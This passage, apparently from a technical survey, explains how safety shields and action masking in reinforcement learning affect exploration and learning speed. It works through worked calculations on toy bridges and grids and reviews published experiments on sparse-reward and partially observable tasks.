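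steps, or about 2.1 million.

A random agent needs exactly as many steps to open the original lock, spread over about a million short episodes. But a reach-avoid shield on the lock blocks the wrong choice in every state, so the agent opens it in 20 steps. This case is extreme because the shield leaves only one action per state, so it contains the whole solution. On the bridge, a shielded agent still has to learn to go forward.

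In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) studied Q-learning that acts at random for a fixed period and then always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They proved that the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem under two conditions. A random agent must spend a reasonable share of its time in every state in the long run, and no severe bottleneck may separate one part of the environment from the rest. The first condition holds whenever actions are locally symmetric, meaning that for any two states, each action that leads from one to the other has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. The share of time in each state is then at least on the order of 1/(SA) for S states and A actions.

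The bridge with walls has locally symmetric actions, because each forward move has a matching move back. The reset lock lacks this symmetry, since one action leads from the tenth position to the start but none leads from the start to the tenth position. In the long run, a random agent spends half as much time at each position along the lock as at the one before it. Liu and Brunskill point out that it is therefore not enough for every state to be reachable from every other.

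For a random agent, dying and restarting wipes out all progress, just as a reset does. Liu and Brunskill use this to explain why the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is difficult, since the player returns to the starting point after each death. Pong also restarts after a point, but from more varied situations, so the restarts do much less harm.

A shield removes only the resets that its specification forbids. On the bridge, the specification forbids all of them, so a wrong move sets the learner back one position instead of undoing the whole crossing. On the reset lock, a designer could get the same benefit by adding "never return to the start" to the specification, but would first have to know that returning to the start is a problem.

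### Dead ends count as much as failures

The same multiplication applies to dead ends that never lead to a failure, such as the locked closet on the toy grid. If each step carries a probability q of failure and a probability d of entering such a dead end, the survival factor becomes

(1 − q − d)ᴸ

An avoid shield removes only q. With q = 0.05, d = 0.02 and a route of 200 steps, the factor is about 1 in 2 million without a shield and 1 in 57 with an avoid shield. The remaining risk of 2% per step still ruins more than 98% of the attempts. A reach-avoid shield also removes d, which raises the factor to 1.

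The toy grid shows the effect on a short task. Equations like those for the bridge give the following results for a random agent without a step limit.

| Shield on the toy grid | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 178 |
| Avoid shield | 1 in 4 |
| Reach-avoid shield | certain |

With the avoid shield, the agent ends up in the closet in three out of four attempts. Each of these attempts lasts until the step limit, so a dead end can waste more time than a pit, which ends the episode. With the reach-avoid shield, the agent takes an average of 41 steps to reach the goal, so the 50-step limit would still cut off the slower attempts.

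Carr and colleagues describe an environment that branches into three regions. One contains neither danger nor reward, one always leads to the goal, and one carries a small risk of disaster. A random agent enters the goal region in a third of its episodes. If the third region is risky whatever the agent does there, a strict avoid shield raises this to half, and a reach-avoid shield raises it to all of them. The effect is small for a single choice but grows when such choices repeat. With ten in a row, an unshielded agent has a 1 in 59,049 chance of making them all correctly, and an agent with an avoid shield has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the combination of many dead ends and distant rewards the bridge effect.

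A shield can also miss a dead end because it does not look far enough ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested a shield with a ten-step horizon on the game Pac-Man. With three or four ghosts, the shield often rescued the player and raised its score, but the player still got surrounded before it could finish the game, because it could already be trapped by the time capture was less than ten steps away.

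### Conditions for the argument

Blocking fatal actions should improve the odds only if those actions lie where the agent explores. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) tested shielded and unshielded Q-learning on slippery grids of increasing size. On grids with pits next to the direct route, the shield made almost no difference at the three smallest sizes. At the two largest, the unshielded agent still could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. On another set of grids, the shield had hardly any effect at any size, which Tappler and colleagues suggest may be because the pits lay farther from the best routes. We would expect this pattern from the survival factor, since qL is small on short routes and on routes far from danger. The match is only approximate, because their shields were learned during training and the agent also received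 penalties for falling.

The shield must also leave a reasonably short route open. In two bridge-crossing tasks in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield ruled out the short, risky path, and PPO learned much more slowly than it did without the shield. To see why, suppose each step on the invented ten-step bridge carried a risk of only 1%. An unshielded random agent would need about 133 steps per success. A shield that closed this bridge and left a safe 30-step one open would raise that to 30 × 31 = 930 steps, about seven times as many.

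Even on a short route, the agent needs enough time to wander. The shielded agent on the ten-step bridge takes 110 steps on average, and with a limit of 50 steps per episode it would reach the reward in only about 28% of its attempts. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, the shield's effect on random agents varied greatly between tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one. When the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield raised the success rate of random play only from about 1% to 8%. The shield rarely restricted the agent in that task and did not steer it towards the exit.

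These calculations assume that the agent learns nothing from its failures, as in Q-learning when failure earns the same reward of 0 as everything else. A learner that kept a record of its failures, like the one that opens the combination lock in at most 21 attempts, would fall at most 20 times on the ten-step bridge, because each of the ten positions has two side moves. After that, it would explore as efficiently as a shielded agent.

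Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid failure, but they may keep it from seeking the goal at all. In another task by Carr and colleagues, an unshielded agent had to cross a grid patrolled by robots, with a penalty of 1,000 for being caught and a reward of 1,000 for reaching the far corner. The agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots could not reach, and never went to the goal.

More deliberate exploration could reduce the shield's advantage too, although *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) considers it unclear how much such exploration matters in practice. Many exploration algorithms with strong guarantees also assume that the agent can always get back to any state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored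 enough. Twenty falls from a real bridge could wreck twenty robots, whereas in a simulator they do almost no harm.

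## How does the learner turn safer episodes into faster learning?

The calculations in the previous section describe an agent that moves at random and learns nothing. A real learner improves its policy using its attempts, and a shield affects both the data it learns from and how it must compute its updates.

### More rewards in the data

A policy-gradient learner on the invented ten-step bridge might update its policy after every batch of 2,000 steps. Without a shield, only about one batch in 410 contains a success under random play, and the other batches leave the policy unchanged. If a shield blocks the side moves, an average batch contains about 18 successes.

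A success is informative only if other attempts turn out worse. The shielded agent always reaches the goal eventually, so if every arrival returned exactly 1, forward and backward moves would get the same credit. Separating them requires either a step limit or discounting, which gives earlier arrivals a higher return. With γ = 0.99, a forward move at the start followed by random play returns 0.438 on average, against 0.430 for a backward move. At the last position before the goal, the average returns are 1 and 0.78, so the learner gets its clearest signal near the goal. A success without a shield is more informative because it consists almost entirely of forward moves, but it is very rare.

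The effect on Q-learning is similar. Suppose the learner replays batches of 32 steps from a buffer that holds its latest 100,000. Under random play without a shield, the buffer contains no rewarded step about 89% of the time, because old successes drop out before new ones arrive. Half of the steps in the buffer are falls into the river. With a shield, the buffer holds about 900 rewarded steps, and about a quarter of batches include at least one. Replay can therefore start spreading the reward's value back along the bridge early in training.

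### Putting the mask into the update

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write action masking as

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s)

where φ(s, a) is 1 if the shield allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it, and the sum runs over the allowed actions b. Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

A policy network usually outputs a score for each action, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To mask an action, programmers replace its score with a very large negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions, in which the agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the score of the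 chosen action and lowers the rest. If the third action is masked, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update adjusts only the choice among the other three.

Huang and Ontañón proved that this is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either keeps a score or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. They also tested a naive version that chose actions with the mask but computed the gradient without it. Its policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map of their test game, it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version. But on the smallest map, the naive version ended up collecting more reward.

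Q-learning needs a different correction. The maximum in its target should include only the actions that the shield allows:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ allowed in s′

The toy grid from the first section shows what goes wrong if the learner's target includes blocked actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learner starts with a mistaken estimate of 1.2 for going south from B4. An unshielded agent would try the move, slide into the pit and correct the estimate, but a shielded agent can't correct it because the shield blocks the move. The target still uses that estimate, so going west from B5 seems to be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, while stepping onto the goal is worth only 1. The agent therefore turns back to B4 when it is one step from the goal. There it walks into the north wall forever, because staying in B4 also seems to be worth 1.08.

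When value estimates in a table start at 0, the estimate for a blocked action is too high if every step gives a reward of −1, but not if no reward is negative. Neural networks can also produce arbitrary values for actions absent from their training data.

### When the shield overrides the agent

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce a shield: masking, replacement and projection. Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a random allowed action or a fixed fallback. Projection executes the allowed action closest to the proposal. These methods produce different behaviour from the same policy. Suppose the agent in B1 on the toy grid strongly but mistakenly prefers to go south onto the ice.

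| Executed action in B1 | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 30% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Masking | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Replacement with "west" | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0% |

Masking keeps the agent's relative preferences among the allowed actions. Random replacement makes the agent explore more and use what it has learned less, while a fixed fallback makes it repeat the same action. Projection picks the allowed action closest to the blocked one, so it needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but not for moves such as north and south. If a car can steer from −1 to 1 and the shield allows nothing above 0.2, projection turns every proposal above 0.2 into exactly 0.2, so the learner tries 0.2 much more often than the settings below it.

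Replacement and projection also raise the question from the first section of which action should get the reward. For an agent in B1 that proposes south and ends up going east, Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record the step:

- Credit south with the reward that followed. The agent may come to consider south as good as east.
- Credit south, but subtract a penalty for the unsafe proposal.
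- Credit east, which describes correctly what happened in the environment.
- Store two records, one that credits east and one that penalises south.

Whether it is better to credit the executed action or the proposed one depends on the algorithm. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning can learn from actions from any source, so crediting the executed action suits them. On-policy learners such as PPO assume that the actions in their data came from their current policy, so Krasowski and colleagues expect crediting the proposed action to work better for them. With a mask on a discrete list of actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, because the agent can only propose actions that the environment will execute.

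Krasowski and colleagues found that penalties for unsafe proposals improved training on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. Neither task required the agent to find a distant goal. When a task does require this, such penalties can keep the agent from trying at all.

Huang and Ontañón observed something similar in agents that were penalized for invalid actions instead of having them masked. In their strategy game, a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action reached an average return of 40. Agents with a penalty of 1 found their first reward about equally early, after some 2,650 steps, but finished training with a return of 0. By then they had stopped harvesting as well as choosing invalid units.

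### Fewer actions to try

In the same game, an invalid order only wastes a step, so the game shows how much a learner can gain just from having fewer actions. To give an order, the agent must first select a cell that contains one of its units. Usually only two cells qualify, so a random choice is valid with probability 2/16 on the smallest map and 2/576 on the largest. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO for 500,000 steps on each of four maps and averaged the results over four random seeds. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target but did not check other parts of an order.

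| Map | First reward, with mask | First reward, with penalties | Final return, with mask | Best final return, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 350 steps | 2,550–3,000 steps | 40 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 250 steps | 7,850–17,150 steps | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 400 steps | 2,000–2,200 steps | 40 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 350 steps | 7,000–9,600 steps | 40 | 0.5 |

The ranges cover penalties from 0 to 1. Every agent found a reward within the first 4% of training, but only the masked agents learned to harvest on the three larger maps. The others failed because most of their later actions were still invalid or they had learned to avoid acting.

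On the ten-step bridge, by contrast, removing two harmless moves out of four only doubled the speed of the search. The gain from a shorter list of actions depends on the list's original length. By shortening the list, a safety shield that blocks one action in four will speed up the search far less than a mask that excludes 574 cells out of 576.

### No failure penalties

A penalty for failure can have the same effect, as it did for the agent that hid in a corner of Carr and colleagues' patrolled grid. Each step on that grid also subtracts 1 from the score, so an agent that hides for the whole episode scores about −100.

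Suppose an agent that sets out for the goal earns the reward of 1,000 with probability p and otherwise gets caught and loses 1,000. Ignoring the small cost of the steps, its average return is

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000

Setting out is better than hiding only if p, the chance of success, is above 0.45. An agent that is still learning will rarely succeed that often, so its average return will usually be higher when it hides in the corner. A shield prevents the robots from ever catching the agent, so a failed attempt scores no lower than hiding. Even a small chance of success then makes setting out the better choice.

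Frequent large penalties can also obscure the rare positive reward. In the maze with hidden traps, where the rewards are again 1,000 and −1,000, a random agent without a shield ended about 95% of its episodes with a large loss. A learner that averages over such episodes first learns how bad failure is, and needs many more episodes to learn which early moves lead to the exit.

### When slow credit favours the wrong region

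Carr and colleagues also use their environment, which has a harmless dead end, a safe region and a risky region, to explain how slow credit assignment can mislead a learner. If the risky region offers a shorter route to the reward, value propagates back along it faster, and the learner can rate that region best even when it is the worst.

Suppose that the safe route takes ten moves and the risky one takes four. The last move on the risky route has a 2% chance of disaster, which gives a reward of −100 instead of 1. The learner uses one-step Q-learning with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and estimates that start at 0. It chooses the region with the highest estimate, but picks at random in 10% of episodes and whenever estimates are tied.

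After about 12 episodes, the agent has entered each region roughly four times. In 92% of cases no disaster has happened yet, and the fourth success raises the estimate for the risky region to 0.73, although its true value is −0.74. The safe region is worth 0.39, but its estimate stays at 0, the same as the dead end's, until the tenth visit. From now on, the agent enters the risky region in 93% of its episodes and the safe one in about 3%. At that rate, the six more visits the safe region needs would take 180 episodes. A disaster usually changes the agent's behaviour before then, after an average of 50 visits to the risky region.

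With an avoid shield blocking the risky region, the agent chooses at random between the dead end and the safe region, so it takes about 20 episodes to make its ten safe visits. With a reach-avoid shield, it takes ten episodes. Both shields help by removing alternatives that would draw the agent away while value is still propagating along the safe route, but neither makes the value propagate faster.

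### Masks for continuous actions

Masking a list of actions is easy, but a robot may choose its motor forces from a continuous range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three masks for continuous actions. The masks require the set of allowed actions to be convex, with no gaps or dents.

The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions onto the allowed set along straight lines from the allowed set's centre. In the steering example, the allowed range from −1 to 0.2 has its centre at −0.4. A proposal of 0.65 lies three-quarters of the way from that centre to the upper end of the full range, so the mask maps it to 0.05, three-quarters of the way from the centre to the allowed limit. This mapping doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the learner can use the ordinary policy gradient. The generator mask lets the agent choose coordinates in a box and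 converts them into an allowed action. The distributional mask sets the policy's probability to zero outside the allowed set, as masking does for discrete actions.

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with random replacement on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds. In Seeker, a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two others involve stabilising a drone, and in Walker2D a two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a power limit. The table gives the average return of the trained agents.

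| Task | Share of actions allowed | Plain PPO | Replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Drone in 2D | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

The masks beat plain PPO on every task, but they clearly beat replacement only on Seeker and Walker2D. Krasowski and colleagues had found that replacement worked best on average across five learning algorithms. Their continuous mask could only represent the allowed actions as a box with the same centre as the full range, which can exclude many safe actions. For the 2D drone, Stolz and colleagues often found no usable box.

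Walker2D comes closest to the survival problem of the previous section. More than 92% of the possible actions exceeded the power limit, which ended the episode, and plain PPO learned nothing useful. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than it did with the ray mask. PPO could therefore learn to walk, but not while its episodes kept ending early. The mask let it learn almost as well while staying within the limit.

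All four tasks give rewards throughout the episode, so the experiments do not test whether masking helps an agent find rare rewards. The masks also take time to compute. Training on Seeker took about 3 minutes with plain PPO and 42 minutes with the generator mask, most of it spent working out which actions were allowed. The distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours on Walker2D, where plain PPO took 21 minutes.

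### Blocking actions that cannot be optimal

A shield can also block actions that are safe but useless. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, call an action non-permissible if it can never be part of an optimal solution. On the toy grid, walking into a wall is safe and leaves the goal reachable, but it is non-permissible because it wastes a step. Listing every such action would amount to solving the task, so in practice the designer writes a few rules for obvious cases and leaves the rest to learning.

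Politowicz and colleagues treat unsafe actions as a special case of non-permissible ones. They assume that an unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, and infer that such an action can't be optimal. This inference can fail if ordinary steps have negative rewards. Suppose failure gives a reward of −2 and the goal is 20 steps away, with a reward of −1 for each of the first 19 steps and 10 for the last. Failing at once then gives a higher return (−2) than reaching the goal (−9). The method also assumes a deterministic environment.

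They tested simple rules on three tasks, with five runs each:

- In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. Once the pole leans by more than 3 degrees and is still falling, the shield blocks pushing the cart away from the side to which it leans. The shielded agent converged in 200 episodes, while a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a refinement of DQN, had not converged after 500.
- In a driving simulator, the shield reverses the steering if the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge and the agent steers further outwards. The shielded agent converged in 40 episodes. The same algorithm without a shield took far longer.
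- In the game Flappy Bird, the shield makes the bird flap when it is below the next gap and stops it from flapping when it is above. This reduced training from 1,750 to 1,550 episodes, which saved more than 20 hours.

A shield built in advance from a safety specification led to worse final performance on all three tasks. Politowicz and colleagues attribute this partly to that method crediting the action the agent proposed instead of the one executed, which agrees with what Krasowski and colleagues expect for off-policy learners. But the competing shields also blocked different actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit. Politowicz and colleagues also didn't test their own shield with only the safety rules, which would have shown how much the additional blocking contributed. In all three tasks the agent mainly has to keep going without failing, so the speed-ups may not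 carry over to tasks where it must first find a distant goal.

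## What have experiments on sparse-reward tasks found?

If a shield works mainly by keeping the agent alive, it should help most when the agent has to cross dangerous ground to reach its only reward. Most experiments on such tasks have used small grid worlds, where shielded agents usually did better. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from faster learning, because a shield can raise an agent's score even if the agent learns nothing.

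### Six tasks with limited sight

Carr and colleagues tested reach-avoid shields on six tasks in which the agent can't see its exact state. In Obstacle, the maze with hidden traps from earlier sections, the agent observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. It doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it. The formal model for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of observations and a rule for which observation each state can produce.

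A component called a state estimator keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, known as the belief support. After action a and observation z, the list B becomes

B′ = all states s′ that can produce z and have P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B

Suppose an agent on the toy grid observes only whether it has reached the goal or a pit, and it could be in either B4 or B5. A shield must block north, which is fatal in B5, even if the agent is in B4. If the agent goes east and the episode continues, it must have been in B4, so it is now in B5.

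The shield allows an action only if, for every list that could result, some policy is still certain to reach the goal without a failure. Carr and colleagues could compute the shield without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards.

| Task | What the agent must do | Rewards | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of hidden traps | 1,000 at the exit, −1,000 in a trap, −1 per step | 37 | 2 s |
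| Refuel | Drive a rover to the opposite corner without running out of energy | 10 at the goal | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | 10 for the rock, 10 for delivery, −10 for a dangerous rock | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door while a faster robot gives chase | 10 at the door | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 1,000 for meeting it, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per step | 4,705 | 116 s |
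| Avoid | Cross a grid patrolled by robots | 1,000 at the far corner, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step | 5,976 | 167 s |

Three of the tasks penalize the agent at every step, so their rewards are not strictly sparse. But the penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't indicate where the goal is.

Carr and colleagues trained five algorithms with and without the shield: DQN, DDQN, PPO, REINFORCE and soft actor-critic (SAC). REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that updates the policy after complete episodes. SAC rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied, and the version tested also had a memory for past observations. They trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, except in Evade, where the limit was 350.

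### Higher returns, but how much learning?

Averaged over the six tasks, REINFORCE violated the safety specification in 3,153 of its 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The shielded agents also generally reached higher returns, and reached them earlier in training. In Avoid, the unshielded agent that hid in the corner settled at a return of −100, while the best policy gets 991.

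The benefit of shielding varied between tasks and algorithms. The shield barely helped in Evade, and in Refuel it lowered the return when episodes were very short. In Intercept, DQN and DDQN struggled to reach the best policy even with a shield. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two algorithms may have had too little data to learn to interpret the lists of possible states.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues claimed in the abstract of an early draft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, that shielded agents need "an order of magnitude fewer training episodes". In the abstract published in 2023, they claimed only that a shield can improve the rate of convergence and the final performance. The weaker claim fits the results better because the effect depended heavily on the task.

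A shielded agent can also earn a high return without learning much. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield should average around −900, because about 95% of its episodes end with a large loss. With the shield, a random agent that reaches the exit in the average time of 47 steps earns about 1,000 − 47 = 953. No policy can earn more than 1,000 in this task, so learning can raise that return by fewer than 50 points.

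The other tasks leave more room for learning. In Evade, for example, an agent that acts at random with the shield reaches the door in only 8% of episodes. Agents that trained with a shield also kept much of their advantage after Carr and colleagues removed the shield, so they had learned something themselves.

Some published curves average over all six tasks, after rescaling each return to lie between 0 and 1. In Avoid, the rescaling adds 1,000 to the return and divides the sum by 2,000. An agent that never leaves its corner gets a return of −100, which becomes 0.45. An average near the middle of this scale can therefore include agents that never try to reach the goal.

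### Is it the blocking or the information?

A shield for these tasks relies on a state estimator, which lists the states the agent could be in. That list could help the agent even without a shield, so Carr and colleagues also trained unshielded agents that received it as an extra input. The list sped up learning in some tasks, though less than the shield did.

The list could also help shielded agents. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn from observations alone, because it had to learn both where it might be and how good each position was. It learned much faster with the list as input.

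The list alone is not enough to keep an agent safe, as an example from the same maze shows. At one point the agent could be in either of two columns. DQN estimated a value of 784 for going south and 733 for going west, so it went south. South was a good move in the first column but led towards a trap in the second. When the list contained only states in the second column, DQN's estimate for south was −456. DQN chose south despite the possible crash because its estimate of the average outcome was higher. A shield blocks a move if any state on the list makes it unsafe.

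In a further test in Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the shield's information as input. The agent received the observation, the list of possible states and the action mask, which marks the actions that the shield would allow, but it could still choose other actions. A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better.

To the unshielded agent, the mask is at first just another set of numbers, and the agent can learn that a 0 marks a fatal action only by taking such actions and crashing. The result therefore supports the idea that removing fatal actions helps more than describing them. However, the test used the one task in which random play with a shield already earns close to the maximum return. It shows that an agent earns a higher return when fatal actions are blocked than when they are only marked, but it is weak evidence that the shielded agent learned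 faster.

Carr and colleagues also let the agent see the full state. REINFORCE then quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. On these small grids, a distant reward alone therefore didn't prevent learning, but the agent failed when it also couldn't see the full state. We can't conclude from these tasks alone that a shield is necessary whenever the reward is far away.

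### Islands and bridges

*Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (Haas-Heger, 2021), a doctoral thesis on robotic hands, tested shields on a task that the agent can observe fully. The idea came from turning an object between a robot's fingers. Each stable grasp is like an island, and moving a finger to a new position is like crossing a narrow bridge to the next. If the grasp becomes unstable on the way, the robot drops the object.

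In the simplified test task, the agent is a point that moves around a two-dimensional map of islands and bridges. Each action is a small step in any direction. The start and goal are random, and the episode ends when the agent steps off the safe area or comes within a set distance of the goal. Haas-Heger trained PPO with two kinds of reward: a sparse reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, and a dense reward equal to minus the distance to the goal at every step.

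For each reward, the thesis compared training without a shield to training with two different ones:

- The simple shield cancels any step that would leave the safe area, so the agent stays where it is.
- The smart shield replaces such a step with the closest one that stays inside, which is the projection method from the previous section.

Both shields check only the next position. This is enough here because the point has no momentum and can always stop.

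Under either reward, agents trained with either shield succeeded much more often than agents trained without one. The two shields performed similarly, but only the smart shield produced policies that always reached the goal. With the simple shield, a policy that always picks the same action in a given position can get stuck, because the shield cancels the same action every time. To succeed every time, the agents also needed surprisingly large neural networks for such a small map.

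Without a shield, PPO did better with the sparse reward than with the dense one, probably because the dense reward is negative everywhere and stops when the agent falls. Falling immediately can therefore score higher than reaching the goal. If the goal is ten steps away, an agent that walks straight there collects penalties of 10, 9, 8 and so on, for a total of −55, while one that immediately steps off the island gets only −10.

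The experiment separates the effect of the shield from that of limited sight, which Carr and colleagues' tasks do not. But the shields stayed on when success was measured. This gave the shielded agents an advantage that did not depend on learning, because they could fail only by not arriving in time.

### A slippery cliff and an adversary

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released MiniGridSafe, an extension of the MiniGrid grid worlds that adds slippery tiles and moving opponents. It automatically generates a model of each environment, and their tool computes a shield from that model. They compared PPO with action masking to ordinary PPO, averaging over five runs for each setting.

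In the first environment, the agent has to reach a goal near lava. On slippery tiles, it has a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on which way the tile slopes. The reward is 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested two risk thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001. The agent must stay further from the lava when the threshold is stricter.

With either shield, the agent collected high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An agent trained with PPO alone still reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Since PPO could find the goal without a shield, shielding mainly made learning faster and safer in this environment.

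In the second environment, an adversary can catch the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step, so 100 steps of waiting lose as much reward as being caught. The adversary in the example follows a patrol route, but the shield is designed as if it might do anything, and uses a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

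This difference makes sense because lava stays in one place, so a learner can find a safe route and repeat it. An adversary moves, so whether a step is safe depends on the positions of both the learner and the adversary, which gives the learner many more combinations to try. Shielding determines which steps are unsafe in each combination before training begins.

Each shield was built from an exact model of its environment, and the experiment had no control that received the same information without the blocking. The results therefore show only how much the model and the shield help together. The tool also has to list every state, which limits it to small environments.

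### Larger grids from smaller shields

Partial observability makes shields especially hard to compute, because an environment with 101 states has 2¹⁰¹ − 1 possible lists of where the agent might be. In their 2025 paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the environment into parts.

1. Divide the maze into four quadrants. Add to each quadrant the cells just outside it that the agent can reach in one move.
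2. Give each quadrant a local goal. If it contains the exit, that is the goal. Otherwise, the goal is to leave for a neighbouring quadrant from which a path leads to the exit.
3. Compute a small shield for each quadrant.
4. During training, keep track of the possible states in each quadrant, and allow an action only if all the small shields allow it.

For tasks with a second robot, the grid was divided by the positions of both the agent and the robot, giving 16 parts. Computations that took more than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) counted as timed out.

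| Task | Grid width | States in the full model | One large shield | Combined small shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle | 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel | 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept | 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept | 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that its method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other approaches can, but the state counts it lists show a smaller improvement. The largest model for which a single shield finished had 10,368 states. The largest model of known size that needed combined shields had 49,235, about five times as many.

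The combined shields also helped agents reach the goal. The table gives the average share of successful runs.

| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% |
| One large shield | 90% | 95% |
| Combined small shields | 75% | 95% |

Agents needed slightly more training with the combined shields than with a single large one. A small shield accounts only for its own part of the environment, so it does less to ensure that the agent reaches the final goal. Both kinds of shield prevented all violations. The figures for violations without a shield are identical to those in the earlier paper, although that paper averaged over six tasks and this one covers four. The two sets of figures probably come from the same runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

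On grids too large for a single shield, agents with combined shields converged after about 3,500 episodes and clearly outperformed unshielded agents. Carr and colleagues reduced the number of episodes to about 2,000 by also starting some inside the separate parts of the grid. Some of those starting points are presumably closer to the goal, which would make the reward easier to find and let credit propagate over fewer steps.

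### How much of the gain is prior knowledge?

The main objection to these comparisons is that a shield contains knowledge of the environment. An unshielded agent has to discover where the traps are, while a shielded agent gets that information in advance, so a higher score doesn't show that the shielded agent learns faster.

A reach-avoid shield can contain much of the solution, because computing it means showing that some policy is certain to reach the goal. A designer could use such a policy without any reinforcement learning. The learner still has to find a faster route or collect more reward along the way.

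Defenders of shielding can reply that the knowledge it requires is often available. In their early draft, Carr and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems commonly work with models, and often know which transitions are possible even if the exact probabilities are uncertain. They add that nobody can guarantee safety during learning without some prior knowledge of the environment. Haas-Heger argues that it is wasteful to spend training time on an aspect of the task for which good analytical tools exist. For the robotic hand, a physical analysis can determine whether a grasp is stable, so the learner only has to work out how to turn the object.

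This is a good reason to use a shield when a model exists, but the right baseline for measuring the shield's effect on learning depends on the question. Comparing the shielded learner with an unshielded one that has the same information, as in the test with the action mask, shows whether blocking helps beyond the information it is based on. To measure what the learner adds, the baseline should be a random agent with the same shield. In Obstacle, that random agent already earns nearly the maximum.

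Measuring whether a shield saves training overall means counting the data used to learn its model. If a designer needs 50,000 recorded steps to learn the model and the shielded agent then trains for 20,000 steps, the fair comparison is with an unshielded agent that trains for 70,000. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much data a model needs by comparing shields built from different amounts of data with a shield based on perfect information. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were not always enough to evaluate the method.

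The unshielded learner used for comparison should also be strong. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a common baseline, an unshielded learner that receives penalties for safety violations. Such penalties can stop a learner from looking for the goal, as with the agent in the corner of Avoid. In their 2023 tests, Carr and colleagues gave all five algorithms a learning rate of 0.03, which is high for PPO, and did not tune the settings for each task. None of the five seeks out unfamiliar states as RND and PC-PG do, so the results show only what a shield adds to ordinary exploration.

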